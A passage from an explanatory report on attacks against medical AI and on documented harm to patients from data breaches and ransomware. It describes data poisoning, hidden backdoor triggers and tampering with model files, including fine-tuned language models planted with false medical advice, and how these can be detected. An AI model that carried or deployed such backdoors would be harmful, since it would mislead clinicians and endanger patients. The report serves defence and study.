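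- Protected hardware can inspect each update where the server's operator can't read it. Everyone then has to trust the hardware.

Differential privacy does not settle the conflict, because its guarantee weakens with every record the attacker adds. At ε = 1, the bound grows from a factor of 2.7 for one record to *e*^250 for 250 records, a number with 109 digits. Clipping and noise may still make poisoning harder in practice, but a bound this large does not guarantee it.

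Hospitals can also check their own data before training. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical project with 50 hospitals, in which one hospital's 20,000 samples include 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned samples make up 0.025% of all the data, which is nearly impossible to detect centrally, but about 1.25% of that hospital's data. The hospital can also inspect its records without sharing them. Local checks don't help if the hospital's own data team poisoned the data.

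### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker can change the model file directly instead of corrupting the training data. The attacker could be a vendor's employee, a hospital administrator, an intruder on the server that sends out updates, or a stranger who uploads an altered model for others to download. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters was enough to plant false medical facts. The researchers checked 1,025 such facts and found that the model still performed well on other medical tasks.

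A hospital that tested a downloaded model on medical exam questions might not notice that it had been corrupted. The GPT-4o version that advised against vaccines scored 78.9% on one such exam, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart. The version that ordered unnecessary scans scored 81.5%, compared with 80.2% for its clean counterpart. A hospital could notice the three-point drop only if it had the clean version for comparison.

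Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned fine-tuning changed the model's parameters more than clean fine-tuning did, but a buyer would again need a clean model for comparison. Rewording the question before giving it to GPT-4o reduced the fine-tuning attack's success by about 43 percentage points on average, but by only about 10 points when the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions.

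A digital signature is better at catching a changed file. The developer signs the model, and the hospital's software refuses to load it if even one parameter has changed since. The Contec monitor described earlier shows the danger of skipping this step, because it could replace its own programs with unchecked files.

A signature can't reveal poisoned training data or changes an intruder made to the model before it was signed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders tampered with ordinary software before it was signed, and thousands of organisations installed a corrupted update that carried the company's valid signature.

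### Finding poison before release

Good provenance records show who supplied each scan and label, when, and what happened to them afterwards. Developers can use them to reject files from unknown sources. The records are even more useful after an attack, because the developer can remove everything from one source and retrain. But they don't show whether a trusted source supplied accurate data. Abtahi and colleagues imagine hundreds of paid actors visiting clinics with scripted symptoms, which doctors record in good faith, so the resulting data would have flawless provenance. The scheme is speculative and would cost up to $200,000 by their estimate, so bribing one person who labels data seems more likely.

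Developers can also search the training data for poison. Tamang tested two methods of doing this on the X-rays and on a set of everyday photos. Both compare the model's internal numbers for all the images with the same label. Clustering divides the images into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of them. The spectral method finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and gives high scores to images far from the average in that direction.

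| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images caught by clustering | AUC of the spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| Photos | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| Photos | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| Photos | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

The 35% limit probably explains why clustering found nothing in the last row, even though more poison should be easier to find. The photo set had 5,000 images in each of ten categories, so poisoning 10% of it added 5,000 false images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the target category. Each group made up half the category, so clustering did not flag either as a suspicious minority. The spectral method would struggle too, because two equal groups lie equally far from their average. A developer who counted the labels would have seen that one category had doubled in size.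 Counting is less reliable in a hospital, where the share of healthy patients can vary for ordinary reasons.

These methods need the training data, which a hospital that buys a model doesn't have. The hospital can instead search for the trigger by running a program that looks for the smallest change that makes the model give the same answer for almost any image. If adding a tiny square in one corner makes the model label every X-ray "normal", the model probably has a backdoor. The search works best for small, fixed marks and can miss a trigger spread across the whole signal, like the filter used on brain recordings. It also requires either many queries or access to the model's parameters, and a cloud service may allow neither.

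### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, a hospital can compare the model's answers with later diagnoses, or with the answers of an older version or another company's model. Abtahi and colleagues propose watching for disagreements that cluster in one group of patients. They acknowledge that they have not tested the idea.

Rare triggers would be hard to find by comparing two companies' products. Abtahi and colleagues put ordinary disagreement between expert radiologists at 3% to 5% of cases. That is 300 to 500 disagreements in 10,000 scans, and a trigger present in 0.1% of scans would add only about ten. The comparison also fails if both companies built their products on the same poisoned base model. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take six to 12 months, but this is a judgement, since they had no real cases to measure.

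Monitoring is better suited to detecting poisoning that affects many patients, such as when a model starts to miss one type of tumour. If the hospital kept the previous version of the model ready, it could switch back and stop the harm before anyone had worked out the cause.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become new training data.

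Diagnostic AI generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Abtahi and colleagues criticize the Act for having no specific requirements for adversarial testing of such devices. They are right that Article 15 sets no particular test or pass mark, but it does require developers to address data poisoning. A company that had never checked its training data for poisoning would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

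These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for some high-risk systems and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, developers of diagnostic AI must follow the EU's medical device rules, which require secure software but do not mention poisoned training data.

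## What is known about harm to patients

Criminals have hurt patients by publishing their medical records, and a ransomware attack contributed to at least one death in London. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone hurting a patient by manipulating a medical AI system.

The evidence for these harms varies in strength. In a documented case, a court, hospital or investigator has connected an attack with harm to particular people. A statistical study can show that harm became more common after attacks, but usually can't identify which patients the attacks harmed. Experiments are weaker evidence than either, because they show only what an attacker could do.

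| Harm | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Extortion and distress after a leak | Documented cases |
| Fraud with stolen medical identities | Documented cases and surveys of victims |
| Discrimination after a leak | Few documented cases, mostly patients' fears |
| Patients avoiding care or withholding information | Surveys and a statistical study, few of them about a particular breach |
| Delayed care and deaths after ransomware | Documented cases and statistical studies |
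| Private facts or records extracted from a model | Inference from experiments |
| A diagnosis changed by manipulating AI | Inference from experiments |

### The Vastaamo case

In November 2018, an intruder downloaded a database of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The database held names, addresses, national identity codes and therapists' notes on what patients had told them, including affairs and suicide attempts. The company had not encrypted the data, and the system's administrator account had no password. Patients did not learn of the theft for almost two years.

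In 2020, the thief demanded bitcoin worth about 370,000 euros from Vastaamo. When the company refused, the thief began publishing patients' records on the dark web and then wrote to the patients. The messages demanded 200 or 500 euros, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. About 20 people paid. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the threats lost their force when news broke that the whole database had leaked, since paying could no longer keep the records secret.

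About 24,000 people filed complaints with the police, a record for a Finnish criminal case. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Two victims described their reactions on Finnish television. One was furious and began compiling advice for the others, while the other first felt panic, MTV Uutiset reported. Strangers could now read what some patients had told their therapists about alcoholism or recovery from drug use.

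Some victims may have died because of the leak. Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for about 1,500 victims, told the court that people had contacted her firm about relatives who took their own lives after the records appeared online. *Vastaamo victims’ lawyer* (Dissent, 2024) relayed her statement from the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Her account doesn't establish the cause of any one death. Many psychotherapy patients are already at higher risk of suicide, and no published investigation seems to have examined these deaths individually.

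French police arrested Aleksanteri Kivimäki, a Finnish hacker with earlier convictions, near Paris in February 2023. In April 2024, a district court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. It found him guilty of nearly 21,000 attempts at aggravated blackmail and more than 9,200 counts of spreading private information, among other crimes. He denied all the charges and appealed. In February 2026, the appeal court raised the sentence to six years and 11 months. It took a month off the seven-year maximum because he had reached compensation agreements with some victims, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

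Kivimäki's conviction became final on July 13, 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear his case. The appeal court had already released him in September 2025 after a long time in custody. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that police have issued a wanted notice so that he can serve the rest of his sentence, and that his lawyer thinks he is abroad. He does not appear to have been caught since. MTV Uutiset reports that prosecutors have also charged a man living in Estonia with aiding the attempted extortion of the company.

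Holding anyone at Vastaamo responsible has been harder. The company went bankrupt in early 2021, and Finland's data protection authority fined it 608,000 euros that December. A court gave the former chief executive a three-month suspended sentence in 2023, but the Helsinki Court of Appeal acquitted him in December 2025. Hård af Segerstad writes in *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* that the ruling raises fundamental questions about when a failure to follow EU privacy law becomes a crime. The ruling was not yet final when he wrote, and the deadline for seeking leave to appeal was February 16, 2026.

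Victims of the Vastaamo leak are still seeking compensation. Their lawyers argue that they deserve more than the usual amount because the leak exposed the most private parts of their lives and also affected their families, according to teiss' *Thousands of Vastaamo leak victims seek higher compensation amid ongoing legal battle*. In 2023, the Helsinki Court of Appeal awarded 7,000 euros to one victim of a breach of patient confidentiality, partly for severe psychological harm.

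In 2023, a ransomware group broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania. When the network refused to pay a ransom, the group published clinical photos of cancer patients undressed for treatment. The network agreed in 2024 to pay $65 million to more than 130,000 people. Patients whose records the group had only copied were due about $50 each, while those whose nude photos appeared online were due $70,000 or more. A count of victims would not show how much more the break-in harmed some patients than others.

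### Why a diagnosis is not like a card number

Patients can't replace a leaked medical history as they can a stolen bank card, which the bank can cancel and reissue within days. After the Vastaamo leak, Finland rushed through a law that lets people change their national identity codes if a serious breach puts them at high risk of identity theft, but they can't change their psychiatric histories. A diagnosis of HIV or bipolar disorder is lifelong, and a genetic result also reveals something about the patient's children.

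Stolen card numbers are useful mainly to people who want money, but a stolen diagnosis may interest an employer, a neighbour or a former spouse fighting for custody. These people can use it to harm the patient without committing fraud, even years later. Even if a company persuades the thieves to delete their copy, the patient cannot check that they did.

Patients can change some of the details stolen from a medical file, and companies could tell them which ones. After a breach, companies often offer a free year of credit monitoring, which may help a patient whose Social Security number was stolen but doesn't help one whose therapy notes are online.

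### Fraud with a stolen medical identity

Medical identity theft means using someone else's name or insurance details to get treatment, drugs or money. For a 2015 report, the Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, surveyed about 1,000 people who said that they or a close relative had been victims. About 65% had paid to resolve the problem, an average of $13,500 each. Some had paid the thief's medical bills, and others had hired lawyers or lost their insurance cover.

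These figures are old, and companies that sell protection against identity theft helped pay for the research. The victims reported their own losses, and people with expensive problems may have been more willing to answer. Many of the thefts happened within families, sometimes with the victim's permission, when a relative without insurance borrowed a card. The survey is decent evidence that medical identity theft can be very expensive for a victim, but it provides little information about how often a hacked company is the cause.

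### Distress, discrimination and silence

*Cybersecurity*, a review of security in digital mental health, describes anxiety, insomnia, shame and anger among victims of data breaches and other computer crime. It also notes that a leak can endanger people besides the patient. For example, therapy notes may name an abuser, and a patient's file may list a relative as an emergency contact. In *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System*, patients expected to feel exposed, ashamed and helpless if someone shared their health data without permission. At least one of them was imagining the experience, so the interviews are better evidence of what patients fear than of what breach victims go through.

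Discrimination is harder to document because an employer who finds a diagnosis online can reject the applicant and give another reason. In *Views on sharing mental health data for research purposes*, participants with mental illness worried that they could lose affordable insurance, a job or custody of their children if their data leaked. One had already been denied life insurance, but not necessarily because of a breach.

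Disclosure to family and neighbours is sometimes easier to prove because its source is obvious. In 2017, the US insurer Aetna sent letters to about 12,000 customers in envelopes with large windows that showed the letters concerned HIV medication. Some people said that relatives had learned of their HIV status this way. Aetna agreed to pay about $17 million.

Patients may also protect themselves by telling doctors less. In a national US survey from 2011 and 2012, analysed by Agaku and colleagues in 2014, 12.3% of adults said they had withheld information from a healthcare provider because of privacy or security concerns. The survey didn't link these decisions to any particular breach. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, 10.9% of participants strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use the UK's public mental health services if they knew researchers would receive their data.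 They were responding to planned sharing, which patients may find less alarming than theft.

In Irish focus groups, a minority of participants distrusted health services, and some of them mentioned past breaches of confidentiality, according to *What influences a person’s willingness to share health information*. They also mentioned disrespect and discrimination, so it's unclear how much of the distrust came from the breaches.

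Using data on US hospitals, Kwon and Johnson (2015) found that a single breach had no significant short-term effect on patient numbers. Repeated breaches over three years were followed by fewer outpatient visits and admissions, particularly where patients had other hospitals to choose from. Some of those patients presumably got the same care at a competitor, so the lost visits don't measure harm to health. The patients at greatest risk may be those who stay but withhold information from their clinicians. Someone who hides drug use from an anaesthetist can suffer serious harm, and the hospital would probably never connect that harm with a breach years before.

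### Why harm is hard to trace to one breach

Suppose thieves steal the records of a million people. If 1% of people suffer identity fraud in a normal year, 10,000 of them would have been victims anyway. If the theft adds another 1,000, researchers might detect the increase by comparing the group with similar people whose records were not stolen. But the breach would account for only one in 11 of the victims, and none of them could easily tell whether it caused their own fraud.

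Harm is also hard to trace to a particular breach because many people have been caught in several. The same Social Security number may have leaked from a hospital, an insurer and a shop, and criminals combine files from different thefts. Delays make tracing harder. Vastaamo's patients received their first threats almost two years after the theft, and the threats could be connected to it only because the thief said what he had.

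In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office examined 24 of the largest data breaches reported between 2000 and 2005, across all industries, and found clear evidence of fraud after four of them. It found no clear evidence linking 18 others to identity theft, but it did not conclude that these were harmless, because investigators often can't find out where a criminal got the data. Thieves have become much better at using stolen data since then, so the figures are not a current estimate.

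Attacks on models would be even harder to trace. No patient is known to have been harmed by membership inference, attribute inference or reconstruction against a medical model. If an insurer inferred a diagnosis from a model's scores, there would be no stolen file to find, and the patient would see only a higher premium. If such attacks do cause harm, patients with unusual conditions will probably suffer most, because their records are the most exposed in experiments.

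### Has anyone been hurt by a manipulated medical AI?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case in which someone hurt a patient by deliberately manipulating a clinical AI system, whether through altered scans, false sensor readings, hidden instructions or poisoned training data. The forged CT scans that fooled radiologists in 2019 were part of an experiment.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a successful attack could be mistaken for an honest error. To confirm an attack, someone would have to suspect it, find an unaltered copy of the scan and compare it with the one used for the diagnosis. Hospitals rarely have a reason to do this.

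However, such attacks are probably rare, since criminals have easier ways to make money or hurt a patient. The evidence is much more consistent with no attacks, or a few undetected ones, than with frequent attacks.

Deliberate misdiagnosis without AI is well documented. Farid Fata, a cancer doctor in Michigan, gave chemotherapy to patients who didn't need it, including some who didn't have cancer, and billed their insurers for it. Prosecutors identified 553 victims, and a judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison in 2015. His case shows that someone will falsify diagnoses for money on a large scale, and that this takes little technology when the person making the diagnosis is the one who benefits.

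Accidental false readings from connected devices can also hurt patients. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors were giving incorrect low readings. A patient who trusts such a reading may eat sugar unnecessarily or skip insulin they need. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. People with diabetes can become seriously ill for other reasons, so the sensors may not have caused all of these. Still, this is the closest real evidence of what an attacker could do by making glucose readings too low, and it suggests that patients often can't tell when a sensor is wrong.

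### False entries in a patient's chart

Medical identity theft can put a false diagnosis in a patient's record without anyone meaning to mislead a doctor. If a thief gets treatment under a patient's name, the hospital adds the thief's blood group, allergies and illnesses to the patient's chart. In 2007, BusinessWeek described a Florida woman who was billed for the amputation of her foot, although she had both feet. During a later hospital stay, a nurse read her chart and remarked that she had diabetes. This was false, and the diagnosis apparently came from the treatment of the person who had used her identity.

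The patient was awake and could correct the nurse, which an unconscious patient in an emergency department could not do. An AI tool that reads the chart would also treat the false diabetes entry as correct, and might count diabetes as a risk factor in every later prediction.

Ponemon asked about such errors in a 2013 survey of 788 people who had experienced medical identity theft themselves or in their close family. The table shows how many reported each medical consequence.

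| Consequence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 15% |
| Delayed treatment | 14% |
| Wrong treatment | 13% |
| Wrong drugs prescribed | 11% |

About half of respondents reported no medical consequences. The figures are a rough guide at best, because nobody checked the answers against medical records and a patient may not know whether a false entry or an ordinary mistake caused a misdiagnosis. False entries can also be hard to remove, because a hospital may be reluctant to delete something that could be true and must also protect the thief's medical privacy.

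### Delays and deaths after ransomware

Harm to patients from ransomware is much better documented than harm from altered diagnoses, because everyone at the hospital knows when a ransomware attack began. It is only indirect evidence about altered diagnoses, however, because ransomware keeps information from doctors rather than misleading them as an altered scan does.

The FBI received 460 reports of ransomware attacks on US healthcare in 2025, more than for any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Its author, John Riggi, who advises the American Hospital Association on cybersecurity, describes a "ransomware blast radius", in which ambulances take stroke and heart attack patients to hospitals farther away, and those hospitals struggle with the extra patients.

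Dameff and colleagues measured this effect in San Diego, where ransomware hit a group of hospitals in May 2021. They compared the four weeks before the attack with four weeks during it at two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked.

| Measure at the two nearby departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
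| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The attack didn't cause more strokes. Ambulances brought these hospitals patients who would normally have gone to the affected ones. A later study of the same two hospitals found that the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack, then recovered. The drop is alarming, but the study covered only 78 cardiac arrests, and 4.5% is equivalent to one such survivor among 22 patients, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result a lot.

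The best-known estimate of deaths comes from McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023). They linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with records from Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and compared attacked hospitals with others over the same period. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%. The patients who still came in may have been sicker than usual, which would make a simple comparison of death rates misleading, so the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

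About three in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, compared with about four in 100 of those in hospital during a ransomware attack. One estimate is that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The true total is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger patients, patients at neighbouring hospitals and people who put off going to hospital. But it depends on the assumption that the attacked hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, and it doesn't show which patients died because of an attack.

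In May 2017, the self-spreading ransomware WannaCry hit England's public health service and locked some scanners as well as office computers. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day during the attack week, but saw no significant change in deaths. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the increase in deaths found elsewhere. WannaCry's effects lasted about a week, while many later attacks have shut systems down for several weeks, and a rise from three deaths to four among 100 patients is hard to detect without a lot of data.

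A data breach may affect care even when all computers keep working. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) compared 311 US hospitals that had suffered data breaches with others that had not. In the three years after a breach, the time before a patient with chest pain received an ECG rose by up to 2.7 minutes. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more deaths per 10,000 patients. The researchers suspect that new security measures, such as extra logins, slowed doctors down. They had no data on what each hospital had changed, so this is only a plausible guess. Hospitals that tighten security after a breach should check that emergency staff can still open records quickly.

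### Individual deaths linked to ransomware

On June 3, 2024, the ransomware group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Laboratories could process only a fraction of their usual number of tests. Hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as normal, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service appealed for donors. The two hospital groups most affected postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Qilin also published stolen patient data.

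In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital did not say that the patient would have lived without the delay, but this is probably the clearest official link so far between a cyberattack and one person's death. Health service data also recorded harm to about 170 other patients, most of it minor.

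Earlier cases are less certain. In 2020, ransomware forced the university hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away emergencies. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. News reports called it the first death from ransomware, but German prosecutors concluded she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

In 2019, a woman gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a ransomware attack. The baby had the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The mother alleged in a lawsuit that the attack had cut off the screen at the nurses' station that normally shows babies' heart rates, so fewer people could see the warning signs. The hospital denied wrongdoing. If the mother's account is right, the connected heart monitor worked properly, and the baby died because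 too few people saw its readings.

### Boston Scientific's outage

Boston Scientific found intruders in its internal systems on August 25, 2026, and the resulting outage stopped it from making and shipping products. It also affected patients with new heart implants. Boston Scientific's *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) explains which functions still worked:

| Device | What happened during the outage |
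|---|---|
| Heart implant already on remote monitoring | Monitoring continued |
| New pacemaker or defibrillator | The device worked, but staff could not activate the home unit that sends its data |
| New insertable heart monitor | The monitor could record once a clinic activated it, but could not pair with the patient's phone |

A patient with a new insertable monitor had to visit a clinic so that staff could read the recorded episodes. If the monitor recorded a dangerous rhythm on Monday and the patient's appointment was on Friday, nobody would see the recording for four days.

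Boston Scientific announced on September 8 that new activations could resume, according to the American Hospital Association, so the gap lasted about two weeks. The company reported no effect on how the implants worked, and no patient is publicly known to have been harmed. A new pacemaker still paces without a connection, so the main risk was a late warning about an irregular rhythm or a fault in the device. The company did not say how many patients were affected, which makes even this limited risk hard to estimate.

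The outage is evidence that data went missing, but not that any was falsified. It also shows that an attack on business computers can interrupt part of a patient's care without accessing the implant. Monitoring probably continued for existing patients because it ran on separate systems. The company said its cloud-based systems were not affected.

### What a false result does to a patient with lung cancer

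A false negative is a missed disease, while a false positive is a finding of disease in a healthy patient. Lung cancer is a good example of how the two errors differ because researchers have measured both the benefit of finding tumours on CT scans and the risks of investigating them. None of the studies below involved an attack, so applying their results to altered scans is an inference.

Roughly six in ten US patients survive for five years if doctors find their lung cancer while it is still confined to the lung, compared with about one in ten once it has spread to distant organs. This gap overstates the harm of missing a tumour because survival is counted from diagnosis. A patient diagnosed earlier can appear to survive longer even if they die on the same day as they would have with a later diagnosis.

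The US National Lung Screening Trial (2011) avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers to yearly CT scans or yearly chest X-rays for three years. Lung cancer killed 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, a difference of 87. Positive CT scans led to 649 cancer diagnoses, so finding cancer on CT prevented roughly 13 deaths per 100 diagnoses (87/649).

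An attacker who erased 100 such tumours might therefore cause up to about 13 deaths over the following years. The number could be lower, because next year's scan might show the tumour in time. It could also be higher, because the X-rays in the trial also found some cancers, so the comparison understates the value of finding a tumour. The other 87 or so patients would also be harmed, for example by losing the chance of a smaller operation.

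Shorter delays matter too. Samson and colleagues (2015) studied US patients with early lung cancer. Those who had surgery at least eight weeks after diagnosis lived for a median of 57.7 months, compared with 69.2 months for those who had it sooner. Some patients probably waited because they had other illnesses, which would also shorten their lives, so we can't confidently attribute the whole gap to the delay.

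An attacker could add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan. False alarms are common even without an attack. In the screening trial, about 24% of CT scans were positive, and 96% of those were false. Most of these false positives led to at most another scan. But an attacker who wants to cause harm would forge a tumour that looks malignant, which makes doctors more likely to do a needle biopsy.

Wiener and colleagues (2011) examined the records of 15,865 US adults who had a needle biopsy of a spot on the lung. The lung collapsed at least partly in 15% of cases, and 6.6% of all patients needed a chest tube to treat it. Serious bleeding occurred in 1%. A biopsy of a forged tumour would find no cancer, but because a needle can miss a real tumour, doctors might repeat the biopsy or operate. In the screening trial, about a quarter of the patients who had surgery turned out not to have lung cancer.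 This is major surgery that sometimes removes part of a lung, and a small number of patients die after it.

The average erased tumour would thus do more harm than the average forged one, mainly because it can kill. But far more people have healthy scans that malware could alter. In the first year of the trial, about ten in 1,000 people screened by CT had cancer. If malware reversed the finding on all 1,000 scans, it would erase ten tumours and forge 990. The erased tumours might lead to about one death. If every patient with a forged tumour had a biopsy, about 149 would suffer a collapsed lung, 65 would need a chest tube and ten would bleed seriously. A real attack of this kind would hurt fewer people, because doctors would notice the problem long before they had done all 990 biopsies.
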